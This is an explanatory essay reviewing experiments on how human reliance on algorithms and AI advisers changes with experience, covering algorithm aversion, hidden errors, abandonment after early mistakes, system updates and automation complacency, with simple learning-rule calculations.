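Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, asked 143 students at a German university to forecast 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall. Each time, they could make the forecast themselves or delegate it to a computer, and a correct forecast earned them 50 cents either way. The price depended on a random shock and four figures that the students saw in advance. The computer combined the four figures in the best possible way and was right 70 per cent of the time.

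The students knew the formula, and a test question checked that they knew the computer's success rate. They could match the computer by doing the same calculations on a pocket calculator, but only five of them did so consistently. Guessing would be right about half the time. After each round they saw how the price had moved, what they had earned, and what they would have earned by always delegating.

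The students delegated 25.2 per cent of their decisions in the first five rounds, 42 per cent in the next five and 46 per cent in the five after that. The share then levelled off, at 51.1 per cent over both the last 20 rounds and the last five. In the last five rounds, 79 students delegated more often than they had in the first five, 17 delegated less often and 47 delegated equally often.

Since the students knew the computer's accuracy from the start, they had little to learn about it. Filiz and colleagues think the students learnt how poor their own forecasts were, though they infer this from the students' choices. Luck slows this learning, because someone who guesses at random has about a 24 per cent chance of doing at least as well as the computer over ten rounds, compared with about 4 per cent over 40.

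By the last rounds, most students had good evidence against their own intuition, yet they still made 49 per cent of decisions without the computer. The best policy was to delegate every time, so the rise in delegation from 25 to 51 per cent covered about a third of the distance to well-calibrated reliance. Filiz and colleagues write that just under half of the students still had no desire to use the algorithm, but the 49 per cent is a share of decisions, and some of those came from students who delegated at other times.

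The experiment also had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether the remaining reluctance came from aversion to the algorithm or from students' attachment to their own opinions. A student who delegated half the time and guessed otherwise gave up only about 5 cents a round, and may have accepted that loss to make the 45 minutes less boring.

Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider (2022), in *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time*, asked whether algorithm aversion is temporary. Their 474 online participants played seven rounds, which took about 15 minutes. In each round they either divided a stake among three crowdfunding projects, based on which they expected to reach their funding goals, or let an algorithm divide it. The algorithm was a simple statistical model that correctly classified about 90 per cent of the projects in its data. After each round, participants saw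 their winnings and how the algorithm would have done.

The researchers also varied the terms on which people could use the algorithm. The table shows how often each group delegated at the start and end.

| Group | Rounds 1 and 2 | Rounds 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 50% | 67% |
| Paid a small fee to use the algorithm | 33% | 51% |
| Received a small bonus for using it | 60% | 73% |
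| Could adjust its decisions slightly | 58% | 74% |
| Heard how earlier users had fared | 73% | 77% |

Delegation rose in every group, though the rise in the last group could easily have been chance (p = 0.50). It dipped in all groups in round 4, after participants first saw the algorithm make mistakes. In the published regression, an error in the previous round lowered the odds of delegating by about 36 per cent, and each additional round raised them by about 31 per cent, other things being equal. An error therefore cancelled less than two rounds' increase in the odds, much as the learning rule would predict.

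Participants in the last group read that 113 of 160 earlier participants had mostly used the algorithm and had earned €3.11 on average, while the rest had earned €2.40. From the start, this group relied on the algorithm roughly as much as the other groups did by the end. Reading about other people's results seems to have had much of the same effect as seven rounds of experience, although, as Freisinger and colleagues point out, the message combined the algorithm's popularity with its performance.

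They conclude that aversion appears to be temporary. Their data show that it shrank, but not that it disappeared. Even at the end, the group with no special terms made a third of its decisions without the better forecaster. The group that paid a fee stayed clearly below it, and the fee does not fully justify this. Going by the earlier participants' earnings, using the algorithm brought in about 10 cents more per round, and the fee was worth about 4 cents. (Those earlier participants had chosen for themselves whether to use the algorithm, so the 10 cents may be too high.)

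Fatigue might explain part of the rise in both experiments. Delegating saves effort, and people may hand over more decisions as they tire of reading project descriptions or looking at price charts. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a group that went through the same rounds without seeing results.

### Recovering from bad advice

Neither experiment included a human adviser, so neither can show whether people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) made that comparison in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, with 87 participants in Britain. Each participant played the manager of a flood protection organisation and forecast a river's water level over ten rounds, losing money for every centimetre of error. In each round they made a first forecast, saw advice, gave a final forecast and then learnt the true level. Everyone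 saw the same advice, but it was presented as coming from an "algorithm" to 42 participants and from an "expert" to the other 45. The advice was badly wrong in the first round and good in the other nine.

Leffrang and colleagues expected people to punish the algorithm more for its bad start, but found no sign of this. Between the first and second rounds, the change in weight on advice differed between the groups by only 0.007. But with so few participants, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.28, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction.

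Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert's. This difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is significant (0.32, p < 0.05) after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. The formula for weight is another reason for caution, because it gives the same score to someone who shifted their forecast away from the advice as to someone who shifted it towards the advice by the same amount.

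Even if the result is real, it does not show a return to good calibration. Giving the algorithm more weight probably helped, because its later advice was good, but the expert's advice was identical and deserved the same weight. If the gap really widened, people learnt different lessons from identical records. Because the two groups began with similar expectations, the learning rule could explain this only if their learning rates differed, with successes counting for more when they came from an algorithm.

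A longer study, however, found that people's bias against algorithms that err tended to fade. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres (2022) had 401 people make financial predictions over 18 days, outside the laboratory, with advice from a human or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, people used the algorithm's less than the human's, although both performed equally badly. This difference was strong at first and then tended to shrink along a logarithmic curve, on which behaviour changes as much between days 1 and 2 as between days 8 and 16.

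Chacón Hiriart and colleagues also report that the algorithm's disadvantage lasted the whole period and that advice-taking stabilised after the early changes. The algorithm may therefore have lost ground more slowly over time without ever recovering it, which would mean that the aversion did not wear off. They conclude that inaccurate algorithms are more likely than equally inaccurate humans to get a bad reputation.

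Still, the penalty may have improved people's predictions. Bad advice deserves little weight, so the people who kept listening to an inaccurate human may have made the bigger mistake.

A follow-up by the same team has the same problem. In *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?*, Chacon, Reyes and Kausel (2025) compared engineers with non-engineers in two studies, in which 427 participants predicted exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days. Engineers' use of inaccurate algorithms fell significantly over time, and this decline depended on both whether participants were engineers and whether the advice came from an algorithm.

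Engineers may hold algorithms to a higher standard and become more averse to them as errors accumulate, or they may be quicker to notice a bad algorithm and rightly drop it. Participants were already engineers or non-engineers when the study began, so training, interests or numerical skill could explain the difference. The result still counts against the idea that experience always makes people use algorithms more. The learning rule predicts that an optimistic user will rely less and less on an inaccurate system.

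### When users can check each suggestion

Reliance came closest to good calibration in an experiment where participants could check the advice before acting on it. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) followed 201 people through three sessions in one week. In each session, participants searched twice through 12 houses for the only one that met all of a client's requirements, and they earned 25 pence for each correct answer. They could ask an intelligent system for a suggestion, check the suggested house's details, and then submit it or keep searching. Within a session, the system was always right or always wrong, and each of eight groups had a different sequence of good and bad sessions.

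Participants who opened a suggestion submitted it 62 per cent of the time in accurate sessions and 15 per cent of the time in inaccurate ones. In the group whose system was always right, the share rose from 35 per cent in the first search to 89 per cent in the last, and the two-day breaks between sessions barely reduced it.

These participants largely followed the system when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, whatever its record, so habit alone does not explain their agreement. In the group whose system turned bad after two good sessions, only 11 per cent of those who opened its wrong suggestions submitted them. In the group whose system turned good after two bad sessions, 67 per cent accepted its suggestion in the first search of the last session and 73 per cent in the second.

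They could do this because the client's requirements were on the screen, and comparing the suggested house with them took only a few moments. They hardly needed to learn how often the system was right. A person who receives a forecast of next month's sales cannot check it until the month is over. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use advice well when they can check it, but weak evidence that practice teaches them which advice to trust when they cannot.

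Tolmeijer and colleagues also asked participants after each session how much they trusted the system. Trust fell when a bad session followed a good one. In the group that had one bad session and then two good ones, trust rose after each good session. People whose one good session came first reported more trust on average than people whose one good session came last, and the researchers take this as evidence that first impressions matter.

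The averages do not establish that first impressions carry special weight, because the learning rule gives them none and still favors a good start. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and follows the rule with a learning rate of 0.2 and two suggestions per session. The three ratings then average 0.46 for someone whose sessions go good, bad, bad, and 0.34 for someone whose sessions go bad, bad, good. The first average is higher because a good first session raises all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only the third. By the end of the final session, however, trust is lower for the first person, at 0.28 compared with 0.49.

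The study also lost some of the people who would be most informative about lasting aversion. Of the 255 participants in the first session, 52 did not complete all three sessions, and they may have included many who disliked the system. Another 26 never asked the system for a suggestion, so they had no record of its performance to learn from, and the analysis of trust excludes them.

### From fifteen minutes to a working life

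So the evidence that people learn is better than the evidence that they end up relying on machines the right amount. Filiz, Freisinger and their colleagues found that people moved towards the correct level of reliance but stopped short of it. Reliance also changed in the work by Leffrang and colleagues and in the two longer studies, but none of these showed that people ended near the right level. Only the house searches showed people reliably separating good advice from bad.

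The longest of these studies lasted 18 days, and each used one or two narrow tasks. The three single-sitting forecasting experiments also gave participants the correct answer after every round, which is unusual at work, where results may come late or never. Under the learning rule, progress depends on the number of results a user sees. At the same learning rate, ten results close about nine tenths of the gap, whether they arrive within a quarter of an hour or once a month over ten months.

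The machines in these experiments were also easy to summarise. A single success rate fully described the share-price computer, because its errors came from random shocks that nobody could predict. Many real systems are good at some kinds of case and bad at others, and users who see more trials will learn only the overall success rate unless they keep separate records for each kind.

### Preferring a chance to be exactly right

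All of this assumes that people avoid algorithms because they underestimate them. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates aversion based on beliefs about ability from a dislike of choosing an algorithm. Feedback can address only the first kind, by correcting mistaken beliefs. Antoniou's experiment found neither kind when participants evaluated answers to economic questions, so a general dislike of algorithms should not be assumed.

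However, the preference for variable forecasters that Dietvorst and Bharti proposed works against algorithms. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), they attribute it to diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than that between missing by 10 and missing by 12.

This can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose the displeasure a forecast causes equals the square root of its error. An algorithm that always misses by 4 then causes a displeasure of 2. A human is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. The human's average error is larger, at 5, but the average displeasure is only about 1.6. Someone who felt this way and knew both records perfectly would choose the human. More experience would confirm the choice, because it would show that the algorithm is never exactly right.

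Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. In one, according to Chicago Booth, participants would pay more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a higher chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance. Expected earnings were also the same, so a wish to earn more cannot explain the preference. In other studies, people chose between two models with equal average performance and preferred the one with more variable results.

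The researchers also assigned people to forecasting tasks with different amounts of unavoidable uncertainty and let them choose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy. As the tasks became less predictable, both the algorithm and the participants became less likely to make a perfect forecast, yet participants became more likely to choose their own predictions. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

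This is a serious objection to the view that aversion fades with experience, because these participants already believed what feedback is supposed to teach them. The preference would count equally against a human expert who was always close but never exactly right, so it is not specific to machines. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) argues more broadly that people care more about being right than about how wrong they will be on average, even when predicting something as ordinary as tomorrow's high temperature.

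The theory does not explain every case of aversion. In the share-price experiment, each forecast was either right or wrong, so none could be nearly perfect. A person with diminishing sensitivity to error should still have chosen the computer, which was right more often. The students' reluctance to use it in the last 20 rounds must have had another cause, such as attachment to their own judgement or the pleasure of guessing.

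Learning could still change some of the beliefs that the preference acts on. For example, people may be wrong to believe that their own predictions are more likely to be perfect than an algorithm's. In the learning rule for this belief, r would be 1 for a near-perfect forecast and 0 for any other. But near-perfect forecasts are rare in uncertain tasks, so people would learn from experience slowly. If 8 per cent of an algorithm's forecasts and 5 per cent of a person's were near-perfect, it would take about a thousand forecasts from each to tell them apart reliably. None of the repeated-use experiments gave anyone close to that much evidence.

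People's expectations of an algorithm's future performance could change too. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might think a machine-learning system more likely to forecast almost perfectly than a fixed formula with the same record, because the system can improve, but he had not tested this. Later experiments fit his suggestion. In five studies with 1,167 participants and real incentives, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used algorithms more in financial and healthcare tasks when the algorithms were labelled as learning. The label changed people's expectations before they had seen any improvement, so it could also lead them to rely too much on a system that never improves.

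Finally, experience might change the standard that people apply to algorithms. Another Chicago Booth article describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal. They kept to human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would outperform them. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. Showing people only the algorithm's errors does not let them make that comparison. Showing them the human's errors on the same task as well might lead them to lower the goal or drop it, but this did not persuade all of the students who saw such a comparison for 40 rounds.

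## Why learning can fail: hidden results, avoidance and changing systems

The learning rule corrects a user's expectations only if the user sees whether the system was right, keeps watching its results, and uses the same system throughout. The share-price and crowdfunding experiments met all three conditions, but ordinary work often lacks at least one, and practice can then leave a bias unchanged or make it worse.

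### When errors stay hidden

If a system is right in 80 of every 100 cases but only a quarter of its errors are discovered, a user who counts every unchallenged output as a success sees 95 apparent successes in 100. The learning rule then moves their expectation towards 95 per cent, and further practice makes them more confident in that wrong figure.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people never find out about errors. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and people got only about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

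The adviser was usually an OpenAI language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people adopted its answer. Participants in the feedback groups learnt the correct answer after each conversation.

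| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser right so far | Right half the time | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 students who had conversations) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (same experiment) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

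With feedback, people followed an assistant with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the gap between 48 per cent for the bad assistant and 38 per cent for the good one could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

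The percentages in the first two experiments are so high partly because participants had been very unsure about the fifth question. The researchers estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The 67 per cent who switched therefore gave up a correct answer because an assistant with a perfect record argued for a wrong one. Feedback protected students from the assistant that had always been wrong, but left them more vulnerable to a first error by the one that had always been right.

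Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in such assistants and lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, people adopted the AI's answer in 83 per cent of disagreements in the first conversation, which left little room for a rise. But Experiment 3 suggests that trust can also grow. The assistant that had always been right persuaded 67 per cent of those who knew its record and 38 per cent of those who did not. With about 50 people in each group, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

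Participants without feedback in Experiment 3 were more easily persuaded of true answers than false ones. In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81 per cent of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48 per cent when it argued for a false one. Yet those who had resisted its false claims trusted it no less in the fifth conversation. The researchers suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Even with feedback, people often followed an assistant they rated as unreliable. Students in Experiment 1 rated the assistant that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61 per cent still took its last piece of advice.

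Experiment 3 also included groups who saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Without feedback, 16 per cent followed a hint from a source that had always been wrong, while 48 per cent followed the assistant that argued for its answer. Conversation may therefore make hidden errors more harmful, since fluent argument persuades people whether or not it is sound.

### Human advisers and the limits of five conversations

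In Experiment 4, some participants got advice from another participant, who had the same instructions as the AI to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone saw the correct answers. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent of the time. In the last conversation, a perfect record raised the AI's rate from 55 to 90 per cent but made no clear difference for human advisers. In the flood-forecasting experiment, too, good results seemed to raise the weight people gave an algorithm more than the weight they gave an expert.

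These results are not evidence of algorithm appreciation, because the AI and human advisers also gave different advice. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. When arguing for true answers, the AI made false statements in 5 per cent of conversations and the humans in 35 per cent. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94 per cent of those with an AI recognised it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to be more consistent, so they rely more on a machine's good record to predict its next answer. Alternatively, the human advisers may have explained correct answers so badly that being right did little for their reputation.

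Five conversations are enough to show learning when people see the results. With a learning rate of 0.2, four errors in a row would lower an expectation of 80 per cent to 33. But five conversations are too few to show whether people gradually learn subtler signs of unreliability over hundreds of chats. All five took place in one sitting and usually lasted a minute or two, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. The assistant was also trying to persuade people of falsehoods, whereas most errors at work are unintended.

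The design also removed the evidence that many users get from how often a system agrees with them. Someone who answers two-option questions with 80 per cent accuracy will agree with a 90 per cent accurate system 74 per cent of the time, and with a 60 per cent accurate one only 56 per cent of the time, as long as their errors are unrelated to the system's. Someone who is guessing will agree with either system half the time. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that participants were wrong on about half of them and the assistant disagreed with them on half, whatever its record. They cite earlier studies in which participants still had this evidence and could sometimes judge an adviser's quality without feedback.

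The results without feedback therefore apply best to people who cannot judge the subject for themselves. Experts can use their own knowledge, but agreement with the system can mislead them too if both make the same mistakes. Continued reliance on a bad assistant depended on whether people saw the correct answers, so on this evidence it is a situational bias.

### Giving up after an early error

Feedback also stops when people stop using a system. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after the idea that someone burnt by a hot stove will avoid a cold one too. People who repeat what worked and drop what failed become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones.

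The learning rule shows how large the effect can be for a user who is right 70 per cent of the time and has an algorithm that is right 80 per cent of the time. The user initially expects exactly 80 per cent accuracy from the algorithm, has a learning rate of 0.2, and stops using the algorithm once that estimate falls below 70 per cent. The table shows how the effect of the first error depends on when it comes.

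| Successes before the first error | Estimate before the error | Estimate after it | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 64.0% | Stops |
| 1 | 84.0% | 67.2% | Stops |
| 2 | 87.2% | 69.8% | Stops |
| 3 | 89.8% | 71.8% | Continues |

An error in any of the first three uses therefore makes these users stop using the algorithm. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, so about half of them have stopped by then. After ten uses, 68 per cent have. Eventually all of them will, because two errors in a row lower even an estimate of 100 per cent to 64. Although they began with the correct expectation, learning leaves each of them making about ten more errors per 100 decisions than they would have made with the algorithm.

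If the algorithm's results stay visible, most of these users soon return. Someone who stopped after an error in the first three uses needs to see only one success for their estimate to rise back above 70 per cent (from 64 to 71.2 in the worst case), and the algorithm succeeds four times out of five. The estimate then moves around 80 per cent, occasionally dipping below 70 when errors come close together. The share-price and crowdfunding experiments, where delegation rose, showed people the algorithm's results whether or not they used it. They are good evidence that people can overcome an early setback, but only in settings where people can still see how a system performs when they avoid it.

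Slower learning also protects people from giving up on a good algorithm too early. With a learning rate of 0.1, one early error lowers the user's estimate only to 72 per cent, and only about 10 per cent of users stop within three uses. But as Denrell and March point out, slow learners also stay longer with options that really are poor. If the algorithm were right only half the time, 88 per cent of the faster learners would have dropped it after three uses, compared with 50 per cent of the slower ones.

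Many workers cannot stop using a system altogether, but they may consult it less. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even then. In his example, an option's results average zero in the long run, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Across many such learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59 per cent of them are negative.

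This happens because further tries dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. Those tries average zero, so a first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after ten more, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one more. The learner calculates every average correctly, and the bias comes only from which results they collect. Denrell proves the same for people who follow the learning rule used here.

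Even among learners who update perfectly by Bayes' rule, most end up with too low an opinion when results and starting beliefs follow bell curves. The group's beliefs are still right on average, because a minority with high opinions offsets the rest. For people who average their results, the bias fades as results accumulate. They should therefore recover in time, but only if they still consult the system now and then.

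### Rejecting advice again and again

Denrell reports good experimental support for the hot stove effect, but his examples concern risky choices and trust in other people. The closest evidence on algorithmic advice comes from *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), in which 88 people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents, with help from an algorithm trained to find patterns in people's choices. In each round, a player made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept the choice or switched.

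Players won 30.8 per cent of rounds, but would have won 35.2 per cent if they had always followed the advice. When the advice contradicted their first choice, they rejected it about half the time, slightly more in the second 25 rounds (51.3 per cent) than in the first 25 (49.0 per cent). The gap in rejection rates between the half of players who rejected advice most often and the other half widened as the game went on.

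Players rejected contradicting advice 72 per cent of the time when they had just rejected such advice, compared with 26 per cent when they had just accepted it. Part of this gap arises because some players were more stubborn than others. However, the pattern also appeared within individual players' rounds. After players rejected contradicting advice and won or drew, their odds of rejecting advice in the next round were about 2.6 times as high as when the same players had accepted advice and drawn. Even losing after a rejection made another rejection more likely, unless the player saw that the advice would have won.

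Players saw after every round how the advice would have done, so this is not a pure case of the hot stove effect. The users in the worked example recovered because they learnt as much from results they only watched as from results of advice they had followed. But Gill and colleagues found that after a win, players ignored what the other choice would have earned. Making results visible may therefore help less than the learning rule suggests.

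The players may also have had too little evidence to learn from. With two points for a win and one for a draw, following the advice was worth about 4.5 points over 50 rounds, while luck typically moves a player's total by nearly 6. The pattern also changed when the opponent was another copy of the algorithm. Players then rejected advice more often overall (44 against 35 per cent of all rounds), but losing after accepting it no longer predicted a rejection in the next round. Gill and colleagues suggest that players saw little to gain from advice that could at best bring them level with such an opponent.

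### Why over-reliance can be easier to correct

People who rely too much on an automated system can still learn from its errors, but people who avoid it get no evidence that they have underrated it. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, a user who expects 95 per cent will keep using it, and each error they see will lower their estimate. Someone who expects 60 per cent and believes they can do better alone will not use it, and will never find out that it is more accurate than they thought. When users can see whether the system was right, over-reliance should therefore fade faster than under-reliance.

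This advantage disappears when errors stay hidden, and in many jobs one kind of error is harder to see than another. Suppose a bank's software recommends granting some loans and refusing others. If staff follow it, they will learn which customers fail to repay, but not which refused applicants would have repaid. They may come to judge its approvals quite well, but even years of practice would not correct their over-reliance on its refusals. The bank could correct it by granting a random sample of the loans that the software rejects.

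The same person can therefore have one bias towards a system that fades and another that lasts. Which of the system's errors people discover depends on how the work is organised, which may have nothing to do with the software.

### When the system changes

An update to a system can make what a user has learnt about when to trust it out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor knows that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about these patients, even though the software is more accurate overall.

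Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game played by online workers. An AI labelled 150 objects, one at a time, as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, but earned nothing for doing so. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time at first, and its errors followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Accepting every label would earn nothing on average, so players could profit only by learning the pattern.

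Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players, the new version made errors only where the old one had, for example on small blue squares, and their results improved. For others, it made errors on objects that the old version had labelled correctly. Until they learnt the new pattern, those players did worse than they would have with the old version.

A player who keeps relying on the old pattern after an update can lose most of their earnings. Before the update, a player who knows the pattern accepts 80 labels in every 100, all correct, and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall on objects whose labels the player has learnt to trust. The player still pays to check the old trouble spots and accepts the other 80 labels, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong. The right ones earn $2.60 and the wrong ones lose $2.40, leaving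 20 cents, which is $3.00 less than before the update. A player who learnt the new pattern would earn $3.40, a gain of 20 cents per 100 objects.

Updates to real models can also introduce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Each classifier's second version performed better overall, but it got right only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases the first had got right. Most commercial updates probably involve less than a 25-fold increase in data, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption. The researchers found that penalising new errors during training could prevent some of them with little loss of accuracy, but preventing most of them reduced accuracy more.

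In the game, outdated calibration was temporary because players saw every result immediately and had 75 more rounds after the update. Calibration lags permanently when the system keeps changing before users have seen enough results to catch up. At a learning rate of 0.2, a user who starts with the correct estimate lags by an average of 45 per cent of the change over the first ten results after an update, and by 5 per cent over the first 100. Monthly updates therefore do little harm to someone who sees results daily, but someone who sees one result a month may never catch up.

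If a system improves steadily, the lag in a user's estimate of its accuracy settles at a fixed size. Suppose a forecasting system becomes half a percentage point more accurate each month, and a manager learns one result a month. At a learning rate of 0.2, the manager closes a fifth of the gap between their estimate and the system's actual accuracy with each result, while the system's improvement widens it by half a point. The two balance when the gap is 2.5 points. At a rate of 0.02, the gap would grow towards 25 points. The lag leads to under-reliance if the system keeps improving, and to over-reliance if it gets steadily worse.

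Long experience can make this harder. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, a theoretical model not yet tested on people, assumes that users average everything they have seen and been told about a system:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy people were told to expect, κ is the number of results that this information counts for, and m is how many of the n results seen so far were right. Each new result changes the average less than the one before. This makes the estimate steadier, which is sensible while the system stays the same. But suppose someone has seen 200 results from a system that was right 80 per cent of the time, and an update raises its accuracy to 95 per cent. Ignoring what they were told, they will need another 200 results to move their estimate halfway to the new figure. With the fixed learning rate of 0.2, they would need about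 three.

No single speed of learning suits every situation. People who learn quickly keep up with updates but may abandon a good system after one unlucky error. Slower learners forgive early errors, but they also rely on old impressions after the system has changed. Someone who knows about an update could switch to learning quickly by discounting the old record and watching the new version closely, but users who don't hear about it have no reason to do this.

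The experiments by Jones and colleagues illustrate how an update to a chatbot might remove a warning sign that users could have learnt to recognise. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fourth used GPT-5 because OpenAI was retiring the older model. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its assigned answer during a conversation, and in all but one case that answer was false. A user could have learnt that when the assistant gave way, its original answer was probably wrong. GPT-5 never gave way in 702 conversations, although it often argued for false answers. To someone used to testing the assistant by pushing back, its firmness would have looked like a sign that it was right. This is only an illustration, because the researchers had told both models to argue their case and nobody took part both before and after the change.

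An update also does not change the expectations of people who have already stopped using the system. The user in the earlier example who stopped after one error still expects the algorithm to be right 64 per cent of the time, when it was right 80 per cent of the time. If a new version is right 95 per cent of the time, that user's estimate is too low by 31 points instead of 16, and they will not find out unless they try the system again or somebody shows them its results.

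## Why people check less as errors become rare

People can go on missing a system's errors even if they see every result, keep using the system and know how often it fails. The better the system, the less often a check finds an error, and people who have checked hundreds of correct outputs tend to stop looking closely. More practice with a good system may therefore make people more likely to miss its errors, so this bias is a strong candidate to last.

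### The case that practice does not help

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that these biases last in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to then. They found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They concluded much the same about automation bias, adding that training and instructions do not prevent it and that it affects teams as well as individuals. In their account, both depend on attention, and complacency appears when manual tasks compete for it with the automated one.

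Many of the experiments used a simulated cockpit. In a well-known experiment from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants whose system stayed equally reliable throughout noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the effects of task complexity, varying reliability, and occasionally handing control back to the operator, which can prevent complacency. A connectionist model is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. Such a network has no desire to save effort and no opinion of the machine, so complacency may not require laziness or excessive trust.

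Practice with failures might help even if ordinary practice does not. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that the aid might fail.

People who had experienced missed alarms in training later monitored the alarms more closely and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and they made errors of commission about as often as the other participants.

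This qualifies the review's claim that training cannot prevent automation bias, since errors of omission are one form of it. The lack of improvement on diagnoses is weaker evidence than it looks, because a study of 24 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The trainees may also have been reasonable to keep trusting the aid's diagnoses, since an aid that overlooks some faults may still correctly diagnose the ones it finds, and they had never seen it give a wrong diagnosis.

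Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied how automation bias develops as people gain experience with an aid. They found that failures affected people more strongly than reliable performance did. This fits the learning rule, which also implies that a single training session might not protect people for long, because later successes weaken the effect of a failure.

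The experts in such studies are often experienced pilots or controllers who are new to the particular aid. Their results show that experience in the job does not prevent the bias, but leave open how years of using one system would affect it.

### When a check stops paying

People who check less may simply be spending their time well. Suppose that a system is wrong in a share p of cases, that a check catches an error with probability d, that each missed error causes a loss L, and that a check costs c. Checking is worthwhile when

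p·d·L > c

The average loss that a check prevents is the probability of an error, p, times the share of errors the check catches, times the loss from a missed error. If a check takes 1 minute and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a missed error takes 100 minutes to repair, then checking saves time on average only when p is above 1/(0.8 × 100), or 1.25 per cent.

The table shows what happens over 1,000 cases if the user always follows the cheaper policy. The total cost includes the time spent on checks and the losses from missed errors.

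| Error rate | Errors | Cheaper policy | Errors missed | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Check everything | 10 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 20 | Check everything | 4 | 1,400 |
| 1.3% | 13 | Check everything | 2.6 | 1,260 |
| 1.2% | 12 | Check nothing | 12 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 10 | Check nothing | 10 | 1,000 |

In 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 5 per cent, the user catches 40 of the 50 errors and misses 10. At 1 per cent, there are only 10 errors, but a user who sensibly stops checking misses them all, so just as many get through. The user is still better off, because the combined burden of checking and missed errors has halved.

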